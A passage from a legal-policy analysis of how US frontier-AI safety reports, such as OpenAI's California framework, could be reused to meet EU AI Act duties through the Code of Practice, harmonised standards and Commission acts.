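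This public text omits some things the Code requires, so the confidential Framework has to contain them. The public text contains no forecast of when OpenAI expects to reach a new tier. It also describes safeguards such as monitoring and human review only in general terms, without linking specific safeguards to specific tiers, although the Code requires a high-level description of the safeguards each tier would need.

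OpenAI also treats the model-level documents as counterparts. It records the results of its risk assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it describes as the equivalent of California's transparency report, and publishes details in system cards. The AI Office and the public can't be receiving identical texts, because the Code requires the report to include raw samples and other material that a company would rarely publish in full. OpenAI probably uses one body of test results to prepare a detailed version for the AI Office and a shorter one for the public.

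OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider in the EU, where its board oversees systemic risk. The update rules combine duties from both jurisdictions. OpenAI publishes material changes within 30 days, as California requires, and assesses the framework at least once every 12 months. For the EU only, it also promises to write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the Code.

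OpenAI maintains at least three overlapping safety documents and has to keep them consistent: the shared public document, the confidential EU Framework, and its older Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework remains in force as the basis of the company's approach to severe risks, and it may use different definitions.

### How OpenAI merges the two definitions of risk

OpenAI uses the word "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. It defines the combined category as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from its most advanced models, "including" risks that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The figures come from California's SB 53, but because they follow the word "including", they aren't a minimum for every harm, and a smaller or slower one can still qualify. The definition omits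 serious injuries, which SB 53 counts along with deaths, but "severe harm" presumably covers them.

OpenAI closely follows the Code's descriptions of cyberattacks and weapons, so it covers the human-directed cyberattacks that California's definition leaves out. For loss of control, it combines the Code's concern that people might become unable to direct, modify or shut down a model with California's wording on evading control and on autonomous acts that would be crimes if a human committed them.

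The shared document is weakest on harmful manipulation. California law has no equivalent risk category, and OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. The document has no table of tiers for this risk, and OpenAI currently estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better response to influence operations than testing a model beforehand.

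That argument may be right, because a propaganda campaign depends heavily on who uses the model and how many people the campaign reaches. But manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks, and signatories cannot replace tiers with other criteria for those risks. The Code also requires an estimate of probability and severity. Unless the confidential Framework goes further than the summary, OpenAI will need to explain the gap to the AI Office.

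Other passages are also looser than the Code. OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, whereas the Code requires independent external evaluations unless one of two exceptions applies. The Code excuses a company from its six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, tends to do and has access to) have not changed since the last report. OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities and excuses the update if they have not "materially" changed. These differences don't release OpenAI from the Code's stricter wording, but the AI Office could reasonably ask which version OpenAI's staff follow.

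The wording may be loose because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If OpenAI promises there to review its Model Reports every six months, missing a review might breach California law as well as the Code. A company that puts its European commitments into a California document therefore risks letting a second authority enforce them. It can reduce that risk by keeping the public text general and putting precise promises in the confidential version, but this makes the shared document less useful as evidence for EU regulators.

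### What other signatories could do

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have also signed the whole Code. For any model that both regimes cover, each must provide a Framework in Europe and publish one in California. All three had voluntary safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. Each could adapt its existing policy to both laws, or keep that policy and write a separate legal document, as OpenAI did.

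A company that adapts its existing policy has fewer documents to keep consistent, but the policy becomes harder to change because every commitment in it may then have legal consequences. A separate compliance document leaves the company free to experiment with stricter internal rules, though the public is more likely to mistake the legal minimum for everything the company does.

The Oxford Martin study found alignment between companies' published frameworks and the Code's measures, so shared documents look feasible for companies other than OpenAI. But the study used a draft of the Code, which differs from the final version. It also looked at published policies, which describe what a company intends to do, while the Model Report has to contain the results for a particular model.

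OpenAI's vocabulary suggests that the Code may influence American documents more than the reverse. SB 53 refers to catastrophic risk, but the company's California framework uses the European terms "systemic risk", "risk tiers" and "Model Report". The Code's drafters hoped for such influence. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs call the chapter a possible "starting point for global standards". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also thought it might indicate the norms that would shape global expectations.

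### Could a revised Code accept US reports?

Under Article 56(8), the AI Office must encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes, particularly as new standards emerge. According to the European Commission, the office will review this Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027. It will share any new text with the signatories and invite them to sign it. A revision could therefore change how the companies that sign it report, without amending the Act.

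The formal assessment could be quick. The Commission needed about three weeks for the original Code. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), an alert by a Portuguese law firm, reports a similar pace for a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. That code was published on 10 June 2026, the Commission gave a favourable opinion on 8 July, and the AI Board endorsed it the next day. Drafting takes longer. Experts worked on the Safety and Security chapter for nine months.

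A new clause on US reports could take several forms. The last column of the table is a prediction based on the test in Article 56(6).

| Possible clause | What the AI Office would receive | Likely assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories may attach or cite documents written for other authorities | The same information as now | Adequate |
| Signatories may use a US report as the main text of the Model Report, with an EU annex | The same information in a different order | Adequate if the annex covers every gap |
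| A US report replaces the Model Report | A summary that may be redacted | Inadequate |

The first version would slightly extend the rule in Commitment 7. Signatories could cite a California document once they gave the AI Office an unredacted copy, even if they had not sent it earlier for another purpose. The second would help companies more, because they could plan a single report from the start. The report's annex would have to cover manipulation and other European risks, raw samples, detailed reasons for release and plans for further development. The main text could even be the published system card, since the Code allows a signatory to provide its Model Report through a public link.

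Replacing the Model Report altogether with California's transparency report should fail the assessment, because a code must cover Articles 53 and 55 and the California report covers the Article 55 duties only in part. In its 2025 opinion, the Commission accepted the Code's lack of performance indicators because the reporting commitments were adequate. Weakening those commitments would therefore also remove part of the reason for approving the Code, and the drafters would have to add indicators or some other check.

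If the Code named SB 53 and accepted whatever report California required at the time, the state's legislature could change what the AI Office received without European agreement. If the Code named only the 2025 version of the statute, the reference could soon be out of date, especially if California adopts the baseline standards that Governor Newsom has proposed. A clause describing the required contents would avoid both problems. It would also be fairer, because companies could use reports written for other governments.

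The AI Office might be able to get most of the benefit without revising the Code. It can issue guidance on the Code's concepts, and signatories have agreed to read the chapter in line with such guidance. A note explaining how to cite a California report under Commitment 7, with a sample annex, would probably be enough. The Signatory Taskforce would be well placed to work out the format, because its members know which parts of their US documents they currently have to rewrite.

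All of the workable options are reuse by design, in which the company writes a document that meets the European requirements and also sends or publishes it in America. This differs from recognition of US law, under which the document would count because it complied with a US statute. If California repealed SB 53, for example, OpenAI's framework could still serve as its public summary under the Code, because that role depends on what the document contains, but a clause that accepted "any report that complies with SB 53" would refer to a law no longer in force.

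## Harmonised standards built on international standards

Following a harmonised standard gives a provider more legal protection than signing the Code of Practice, because only the standard creates a presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard can also have the same text as an international standard that companies already follow in the United States. A US developer could then use one method in both places and gain that presumption in Europe, with no change to the AI Act. But no harmonised standard exists yet for general-purpose models, and the Commission seems in no hurry to request one.

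### From a request to the Official Journal

Article 40 of the AI Act relies on the procedure in Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards. The Commission first sends the European standards bodies a request that describes what a standard should cover and sets a deadline. For AI, the main bodies are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. They are independent of the EU institutions and can write standards on their own initiative, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains. But a standard is "harmonised" only if the Commission requested it.

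Under Article 40(2), the Commission must request standards for the high-risk rules "without undue delay" and, "as applicable", for the duties in Articles 53 to 55. The Digital Omnibus gave the same paragraph new text on standards that would serve both the AI Act and product-safety law. Osborne Clarke was unsure whether this replaced the old text, but the official version on EUR-Lex describes the new subparagraph as "added". The Commission must therefore still request standards for general-purpose models, although "as applicable" leaves it much freedom to decide when.

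JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the AI standards. According to the European Commission, experts from industry, academia and wider society join it through their national standards bodies. A US developer with a subsidiary in Dublin could presumably apply through the Irish body. Commission officials attend the meetings to catch problems early but do not draft the text. The national bodies vote on the result.

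The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and an annex shows which clause covers which legal requirement. Following the standard creates a presumption of conformity only once this reference is published, and before that it is at best good evidence of compliance.

EN 18286 was the first standard written for the AI Act to get through the whole procedure. It covers quality management systems, the internal procedures that providers of high-risk AI use to make sure they follow the rules. The Commission sent its original request for AI standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that they approved EN 18286 in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's citation to 14 October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the request.

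### What the presumption would give a developer

Article 40(1) applies the presumption to models that conform to a cited standard "or parts thereof", to the extent that the standard covers the duties in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V (Articles 53 to 55). The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk is in Section 1, so the presumption does not cover it.

If the Commission cites a standard on testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a developer that follows the standard no longer has to persuade the AI Office that its method is good enough. If the AI Office disagrees, it has to prove that the evaluation fell short of Article 55. A fine would also be hard to justify, because the Commission could hardly call a company negligent for following a method the Commission itself had cited.

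The developer still has to show that it followed the standard, and it could do this with the unredacted records behind its California transparency report. The presumption would cover only biological testing, so the developer would need other proof for its copyright policy or its work on large-scale manipulation.

A harmonised standard would also affect the Code of Practice, because providers may rely on a code only until a standard is published. Read literally, this rule means a narrow cybersecurity standard could stop signatories from relying on the Code for the rest of Article 55. It would be more sensible for the Commission to let them keep using the Code for duties that no standard covers, but the Act does not explicitly provide for this.

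### How an ISO text becomes a European standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write standards for information technology, including AI. The American National Standards Institute represents the United States in ISO and runs the secretariat of the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, so American companies can influence these standards directly. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that a number of AI-specific standards already existed and that even more were in development.

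The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO allows a European standard to refer to an international one or adopt its whole text. The adopted version usually keeps the international number and gains the prefix "EN". For example, the international standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, became EN ISO/IEC 22989. An adopted standard creates a presumption of conformity only if the Commission has also requested and cited it.

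Medical devices show both the benefit and the limits of sharing an international standard. ISO 13485 sets out a quality management system for companies that make them. The Commission cited the European version under its medical-device rules in January 2022, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) incorporated the same standard into its own regulations from February 2026. A manufacturer can now use largely the same quality system for both markets. But each side still assesses compliance separately. The FDA does not accept an ISO 13485 certificate in place of its own inspections, and FDA clearance does not allow a company to sell the device in Europe.

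The same process could work for frontier AI. If ISO and IEC published a standard for biological-weapons testing, a US developer could name it in its California framework and follow it. If CEN and CENELEC then adopted the text unchanged and the Commission cited it, the developer's existing tests would give it a presumption of conformity in the EU for that part of the evaluation duty. The Commission would have accepted the ISO method without taking a view on SB 53 or on how well California enforces it. A competitor in Japan that followed the same method would get the same benefit.

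The two texts would have to stay the same, however. If JTC 21 added a requirement, such as a minimum number of test runs, the developer would have to meet it to get the presumption. The Commission also cites a particular edition of a standard, so a developer that switched to a newer ISO edition at home might lose its presumption in Europe until the Commission cited the newer one.

### What the state laws require on standards

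California and New York both require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use national and international standards and industry best practice. Neither state requires a developer to follow a particular standard or presumes that a developer complies with the law because it follows one.

Once a developer commits to a standard in its framework, though, California can penalise it for not following that standard, which gives the AI Office some reason to believe the commitment. The Illinois audits could provide better evidence from 2028, because if a framework names an ISO standard, the auditor should check whether the developer followed it.

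California accepts national as well as international standards, which could mislead a developer planning for Europe. Many American companies use the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and a developer can base its California framework on it. But the Vienna Agreement covers ISO standards, so the NIST framework would help in Europe only if ISO or JTC 21 adopted its contents.

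SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to consider the thresholds in international standards when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. An international standard could therefore bring the Californian and European definitions closer over time, which would help developers even before the Commission cited a harmonised standard.

### Does the EU have to use international standards?

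Article 40(3) of the AI Act requires the people who write European standards to take existing international AI standards into account, if these are "consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests". They do not have to adopt those standards, and the condition is broad enough to justify rejecting almost any of them. In practice, European standards work relies "preferably" on international standards, according to the European Commission, and departs from them when they do not fit the Act.

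Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade goes further by requiring governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are almost complete. A government can refuse if those standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The EU lost a case to Peru under this article in 2002. EU rules reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, although an international food standard let sellers use the name with a qualifying word for other species, including one that Peru exports.

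A similar case about frontier AI would be much harder to win. The agreement covers trade in goods, and a company that offers its model over the internet is arguably supplying a service, which falls under other WTO rules. The US government would also have to identify a relevant international standard, and none of the well-known ISO/IEC standards on AI describes how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If it cited a general management standard, the EU could reply that the standard is too vague for the purpose.

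A developer could not bring the WTO case itself, and the EU courts do not normally let companies rely on WTO agreements against EU law. If the United States won, the EU would have to use the international standard as a basis for its rules, but it would not have to accept a report just because a company wrote it under California law. Article 2.4 is therefore mainly useful to American officials as an argument while Europeans are still drafting a standard.

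### Where standards for general-purpose models stand

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that, in November 2025, the Commission was delaying the start of standards work for general-purpose models because it wanted to test the Code of Practice first. Companies might have no legal certainty from standards until at least 2030.

There is no sign that the Commission has changed its mind since. Its request to CEN and CENELEC covers ten areas, such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, all for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's 2026 work programme for standards puts AI first among five priorities, but the summary by CEN and CENELEC (2026) mentions only JTC 21's general work, not general-purpose models.

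The 2030 estimate looks realistic. If the Commission sent a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the citation would come in about June 2030. Work on general-purpose models might go faster because the Code already provides something like a detailed draft. It might go slower because fewer experts know how to test these models, and many of them work for the companies that would have to follow the standard.

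By October 2025, the draft standards for high-risk systems were so late that CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. In the recitals of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council cite the delays as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Providers of general-purpose models, whose dates the Omnibus left unchanged, have had to comply without standards from the start.

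The procedure may change before anyone uses it for frontier models. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012 (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The proposal is meant to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more say in it (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026), but the Parliament and Council still have to agree on it. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, also called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

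The Commission has to request a standard before it can write common specifications, which carry the same presumption. If CEN and CENELEC refuse the request or miss the deadline, the Commission may be able to write the specifications itself.

### Is ISO/IEC 42001 good enough?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the obvious candidate for a standard both sides could use. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", which covers a company's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets these requirements, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

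There is a decent case for giving certification some weight. A certified developer has shown an independent auditor that someone is responsible for AI risks and that the company reviews its own procedures. Having such a management system makes Article 55 much easier to satisfy. The European Commission also accepts that the standard helps companies set up AI management.

But the Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires for high-risk AI. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that the fit was incomplete. CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote EN 18286 instead of adopting the ISO text.

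One difficulty is that ISO's management standards and the AI Act define risk differently. The ISO standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A developer could therefore do well by ISO's definition by managing the risk that a scandal damages its business, while paying too little attention to the people its model might hurt. A careful company would consider both, but the ISO text leaves much of that choice to the company.

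The Commission's objection concerned high-risk systems, and Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, does not require a quality management system. For these models, the bigger problem is that ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify any tests. A certificate can show that a developer has a procedure for evaluating models, but the AI Office needs to know whether the evaluation was state of the art. SB 53 has much the same weakness, so combining a California report with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not show this either.

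Other international texts vary in how well they fit particular duties. The last column of the table is a judgement about how soon a useful harmonised standard could follow.

| EU duty | Nearest international text | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | ISO/IEC 27001 on information security | Good, with additions on protecting model weights |
| Risk assessment | ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on managing AI risk | Fair, but it sets no limits on acceptable risk |
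| Model evaluation | No established text on dangerous capabilities | Poor for specific tests, better for testing procedures |
| Incident reporting | No established text for frontier models | Fair, mainly for a common reporting form |
| Copyright policy | The internet standard for robots.txt, a file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid | Fair, but it covers only part of the duty |

Cybersecurity is the most promising area for a US developer, because many companies already follow ISO/IEC 27001, and a harmonised standard based on it could make up for the limited detail about security in a public California report.

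### What can go wrong before and after citation

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that CEN and CENELEC have adopted, or cite it with a restriction so that some clauses give no presumption of conformity. In January 2025 it cited three cybersecurity standards for internet-connected radio equipment with restrictions. The standards allowed manufacturers to let users do without a password, but a manufacturer that does so gets no presumption on that point. Member states and the Parliament can also object to a standard, and the Commission can withdraw a citation later. A US developer could therefore follow an ISO text in full and find that the Commission has excluded the part it relied on.

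The Commission has good reason to check carefully, because a cited standard has far more legal effect than an ordinary technical document. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued a supplier over crushed stone that made a building's floors crack. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the European standard for the stone, although a private body had written it, because a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The Court would therefore have the final say on what an adopted ISO text means. If American engineers and the Court understood "adequate testing" differently, a US developer's presumption of conformity would depend on the Court's reading.

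In the same judgment, the Court held that the presumption did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the supplier had kept its contract. By the same logic, a European customer could probably still sue a developer for supplying an unsafe model, even if the developer had followed a cited standard.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) complicated the use of international standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four toy safety standards, and the Commission refused, citing copyright. The Court ruled for the organisations because people should be able to read standards that form part of EU law. ISO and IEC, which earn money by selling their standards, challenged the Commission in the EU's General Court in December 2024 over free access to standards based on their texts. If free access becomes routine, ISO and IEC may be less willing to let CEN and CENELEC adopt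 their work.

### Can anyone standardise frontier testing yet?

Article 55 requires evaluation methods that are both standardised and state of the art, which is difficult when the methods change every few months. A test that challenges the best models when JTC 21 begins its work could be far too easy by the time the Commission cites it three years later. A developer could run the outdated test and still be presumed compliant until the Commission withdrew the citation.

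A standard on how to conduct and record tests would stay useful for longer. It could cover the testers' qualifications, how hard they must try to draw out a model's abilities, how many times they repeat a test and what records they keep. Developers in California could follow it now without waiting for agreement on which tests are best, and regulators could compare their reports more easily. But a company could follow every step and still choose a poor test, so the presumption of conformity should cover only the procedure.

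The need to keep test questions secret is another reason to start with procedures. If the public can read cited standards for free, a standard can't safely include the questions from a biological-weapons test. Some would be dangerous to publish, and developers could train their models to do well on the rest. The AI Office would still have to see the questions and answers for each model, so developers would send them confidentially.

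## Commission acts: what the remaining powers allow

The AI Act lets the Commission adopt some rules for general-purpose models itself, as implementing or delegated acts, rather than leaving them all to the standards bodies or the experts who write codes. The Commission could use these powers to bring the content or format of EU documents closer to that of American ones, so that a developer could write one text for both. But it could not declare that complying with California's law is enough in Europe, because the Court of Justice limits what each kind of act can do.

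### How far implementing and delegated acts can go

The main test for implementing acts comes from a dispute over EURES, the network through which national employment services exchange job vacancies and applications. A 2011 EU regulation required this exchange, and in 2012 the Commission adopted an implementing decision on the network. Among other things, the decision opened EURES to private agencies, promoted measures to help young workers move, and created a management board. The Parliament asked the Court to annul the decision, arguing that the Commission had added to the regulation instead of applying it.

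Under the Court of Justice's ruling in *Parliament v Commission* (2014), an implementing act must respect the law's general aims and be necessary or appropriate for carrying it out. The act may give "further detail", but it may not amend or supplement the law, even on minor points.

The Parliament lost on all six provisions it had challenged. On private agencies, the Court of Justice reasoned that the regulation did not reserve the work for public bodies, so including private ones only added detail.

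The same reasoning would help a developer that wants to reuse a US document. Articles 53 and 55 do not require a provider to write its evidence specially for the EU. An implementing act could therefore allow a provider to present its risk assessment in a document first written for another government, as long as it contains everything the EU requires. But an implementing act that treated compliance with SB 53 as compliance with Article 55 would amend the AI Act, because it would replace a duty to run state-of-the-art tests with a duty to follow the company's own framework.

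The Court gave the Commission a lot of leeway in the EURES case, partly because the 2011 regulation had not set up EURES and had left the Commission to work out the operating rules. In the AI Act, the legislature wrote the providers' duties itself, so the case gives less support to a lawyer arguing for recognition.

Delegated acts can go further, but they cannot change a law's essential elements. The Court of Justice explained what "essential" means in a 2012 case about the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on crossing its external borders. The Council had used an implementing power in the Code to adopt rules on patrolling the sea borders, and the Parliament asked the Court to annul them. According to the case note *Where Human Rights Meet Administrative Law*, the Commission thought the power covered the rules because it saw them as an additional measure on border surveillance.

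The Court disagreed and annulled the rules. They let border guards seize ships and take the people on board to a particular place. Because this involved political choices and could seriously affect fundamental rights, only the legislature could make such rules. Deciding whether California's law protects Europeans well enough from dangerous models is also a political choice, and it could affect public safety across the EU.

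The kind of act the Commission chose would therefore make little difference. Commenting on another case, Buchanan, of the European Chemicals Agency, writes that the Commission appears to have more freedom with delegated acts, but that this impression may be misleading. Any extra freedom would not help the Commission recognize US law, because neither kind of act can change an essential element.

### The power that the Omnibus removed

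Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union" until the Digital Omnibus deleted that power. The European Parliament and Council reason in recital 41 of the Omnibus that codes have too little legal effect for formal approval to be strictly necessary.

The recital applies the same reasoning to two other powers. The Commission can no longer formally approve codes on labelling AI-generated content, or impose a single template for the plans that providers of high-risk systems use to monitor their products after sale. For these plans, it must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template, which the legislature thought would give companies more flexibility.

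The argument about codes is slightly circular, because formal approval was the one step that might have given a code more than limited effect. Still, US developers lost very little from the deletion. General validity would have applied to the text of the Code, which has no clause accepting reports written for California. Even if a revised Code had contained one, the Commission's approval could not have lowered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The deletion probably matters more to companies that did not sign. General validity, which the Act never defined, might have let them rely on the Code or put pressure on them to follow it.

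Paragraph 99 of the European Commission's guidelines can mislead readers because it still describes the deleted power. The Commission published the guidelines a year before the deletion, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's alert, dates them to 2026, which would make the paragraph look recent.

### Common rules if the Code is inadequate

The Omnibus left another power in Article 56 untouched. Under Article 56(9), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the Commission may adopt "common rules" for implementing Articles 53 and 55 in either of two situations:

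- nobody could finalise a code by 2 August 2025;
- the AI Office finds, after assessing the code, that it is not adequate.

The first condition can no longer be met, because the Code was ready in time. The second is not met as long as the Commission's finding that the Code is adequate stands.

The Commission must keep monitoring whether the Code achieves its objectives, so it could still change its mind about the Code, and it might also find a revised version inadequate. Its power to act on such a finding appears not to have expired, because Article 56(9) puts the August 2025 date in the first condition only. Paragraph 99 of the Commission's guidelines mentions only the situation with the date, which could support the view that the date applies to both. But a fallback that expired before anyone had tried the Code would be of little use. When the legislature rewrote the rules on labelling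 codes in 2026, it also kept a power, with no deadline, to adopt common rules if such a code is inadequate, so it evidently still saw a need for this kind of fallback.

If the Commission used Article 56(9), it could write rules on the subjects a code has to cover, including how providers keep documentation up to date, which types of systemic risk they must identify, and how they assess, manage and document those risks. It could, for example, create a standard outline for risk documents. The first part might use headings that also fit a California transparency report, and the second might cover manipulation and the other risks California leaves out. A developer could then write the first part once and use it in both the EU and California.

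A common outline of this kind would suit an implementing act, but a decision that California's duties are strict enough would not. Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, reproduces the Parliament's criteria for choosing between the two kinds of act. The Parliament wanted implementing acts to cover the format in which people provide information, and matters that involve no further political choice.

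According to the guidelines, common rules would apply to all providers, including those, such as Meta, that refused to sign the Code. The Act does not say that following these rules creates a presumption of conformity.

The Commission is very unlikely to use this power to help with US reports, because the disruption would outweigh the benefit of saving some duplicate drafting. The Commission would first have to find the Code inadequate, and the companies that signed it would then need another way to show compliance.

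### Common specifications if standards fail

Article 41 offers more legal protection, because it lets the Commission write common specifications that create a presumption of conformity. Before it can do so for general-purpose models, it must have asked the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard on the duties in question, and the request must have failed in one of four ways:

- none of the bodies accepted it;
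- they did not deliver the standard by the deadline;
- the standard does not deal with fundamental rights concerns well enough;
- the standard does not comply with the request.

The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a harmonised standard covering those duties, and the Commission must not expect one to appear within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum on the draft, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on it.

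The Commission cannot yet use its power to write specifications because, as Bertuzzi reported, it has held back its request for standards on general-purpose models.

A request could well fail later, since the standards bodies have already missed deadlines for high-risk systems. But the Commission might not step in even then. The Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules partly because common specifications were late as well as standards, according to recital 40 of the Omnibus.

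If the Commission did write specifications, it could base them on methods that American developers already use, such as a procedure for testing models for biological-weapons risks. As with a harmonised standard, a developer could then use the records behind its California report to show that it had followed the procedure and qualified for the presumption. This is the strongest legal effect that any of the Commission's remaining powers could give a US document.

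The presumption would still come from the procedure, not from SB 53. The Act defines common specifications as "a set of technical specifications" that provide a means of complying with its requirements. A test procedure or a reporting form fits that definition, but a statement that California's law is good enough does not, because it contains no technical requirement.

Under Article 41(5), a provider that does not follow the specifications must justify that its own technical solutions meet the duties "to a level at least equivalent thereto". A US developer could use this clause to defend a different test that it runs for California. However, the comparison is between one company's methods and the EU's specifications, so the AI Office would have to make it case by case, and showing that California's statute resembles the AI Act would not be enough.

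The benefit might also be temporary. Once the Official Journal publishes a reference to a harmonised standard on the same duties, the Commission must repeal the matching specifications. A member state can complain that a specification falls short of the Act, and the Commission may amend it in response. A developer that built its testing around the specification would then have to check whether its method still qualified for the presumption.

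### Changing the documentation lists

The Commission can already use its delegated powers under Article 53(6) to amend Annexes XI and XII of the Act, without waiting for a code or a standard to fail. Annex XI lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, and Annex XII lists the information the provider must give companies that build on the model.

The Commission could use this power to bring the EU lists closer to the American ones. For example, California requires large developers to state to what extent outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. If the Commission added a matching item to Annex XI, the AI Office would get useful information, and developers could copy their answer from the California document.

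But Article 53(6) allows amendments only "in light of evolving technological developments", and a new state law is not a technological development. The Commission would need a technical reason, such as a new kind of test whose results both EU and US regulators want.

The Commission also couldn't cut Annex XI down to the contents of a California transparency report, because Article 53 itself requires the documentation to include the training and testing process and the evaluation results. The annex only adds detail. Shortening the annexes' lists wouldn't affect the copyright policy, the public summary of training content or the four duties in Article 55, none of which depend on them.

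Article 53(5) is narrower. It lets the Commission "detail measurement and calculation methodologies" to help providers complete Annex XI, particularly the entries on computing resources and energy use.

Computing resources are the more promising subject for a US developer, which already has to count its training operations to know whether California's law applies. If the Commission adopted the same counting method, the developer could give both governments one figure. With a different method, the same model might have two official totals, which the developer would have to explain.

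The state frontier laws do not require developers to report energy use, so there is no state requirement to align with the AI Act's. Yet the Commission has done most of its preparatory work on energy. In April 2026 it opened a consultation, which ran until 15 May, for a study on AI energy use, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study may lead to a measurement framework and an energy label, but MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission has no legal basis for such a label under the AI Act. If the Commission needs a new power even to label a model's energy use, it also needs one to let a foreign safety law replace the Act's duties.

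The different verbs in Articles 53(5) and 53(6) also matter. *Opinion of Advocate General Jääskinen delivered on 1 October 2015* described a case in which the Commission used a power to "detail" transport funding priorities to add a new part to a regulation's annex. The Court annulled that act in 2016. A power to detail lets the Commission supplement a law through a separate act but not change the law's own text, a distinction discussed in the case note *Delegation of Rulemaking Powers to the European Commission Post-Lisbon*. Under the AI Act, the Commission would have to put a counting method adopted under Article 53(5) in a separate act. To add entries to Annex XI, it would have to use Article 53(6) and meet that paragraph's condition about technology.

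Both powers run until 1 August 2029 and then renew automatically for five years at a time, unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

The Commission can also change the official template for the training-content summary without a delegated act. The AI Office could arrange it so that developers can reuse what they publish under California's separate law on training data. The summary would still have to be detailed enough for the AI Act, but this is probably the easiest form to align.

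### Moving the threshold

The Commission could also reduce the mismatch between the two regimes by changing which models the EU rules cover. Article 51(3) lets it adjust the threshold of 10^25 operations for the top class of models. The Commission says it could change the figure, add other thresholds, or both, to keep singling out the most advanced models as technology develops.

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it would match the US one. Most providers of models between the old and new thresholds would no longer have Article 55 duties for those models, although the Commission could still classify individual models as posing systemic risk because of their capabilities. This would save developers far more work than any common reporting form. But Europe would get less safety information about those models, and no US frontier law would require a report on them either. The Commission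 would also have to show that the models were no longer among the most advanced, because matching California's threshold is not a valid reason under the Act.

*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of this threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The first priority was the procedural rules for enforcement, which the Commission has since adopted. Those rules could not be used to recognise US reports. Energy reporting, codes of practice and the criteria for placing individual models in the top class had lower priority, and LexisNexis says it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026. The published summary of the priorities does not mention foreign reports.

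### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Possible use for US reports | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a code, Article 56(6) | None: deleted in July 2026 | None | The Commission can still assess codes, but not give them general validity |
| Common rules, Article 56(9) | The Commission finds the Code inadequate | A shared outline for risk documents | Cannot lower the duties; no presumption of conformity |
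| Common specifications, Article 41 | A request for a standard fails, and the Commission expects no suitable standard soon | Shared test procedures and reporting forms, with a presumption of conformity | Technical content only; the Commission must repeal them once a standard replaces them |
| Measurement methods, Article 53(5) | None | One way of counting training operations | Cannot change the text of the annexes |
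| Documentation lists, Article 53(6) | Technological developments | Matching entries in EU and US documents | Cannot remove what Article 53 itself requires |
| Compute threshold, Article 51(3) | Technological developments | The same threshold as the US laws | Changes which models the duties cover, not how providers show compliance |

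## Routes that need new law: an EU–US agreement or an amendment

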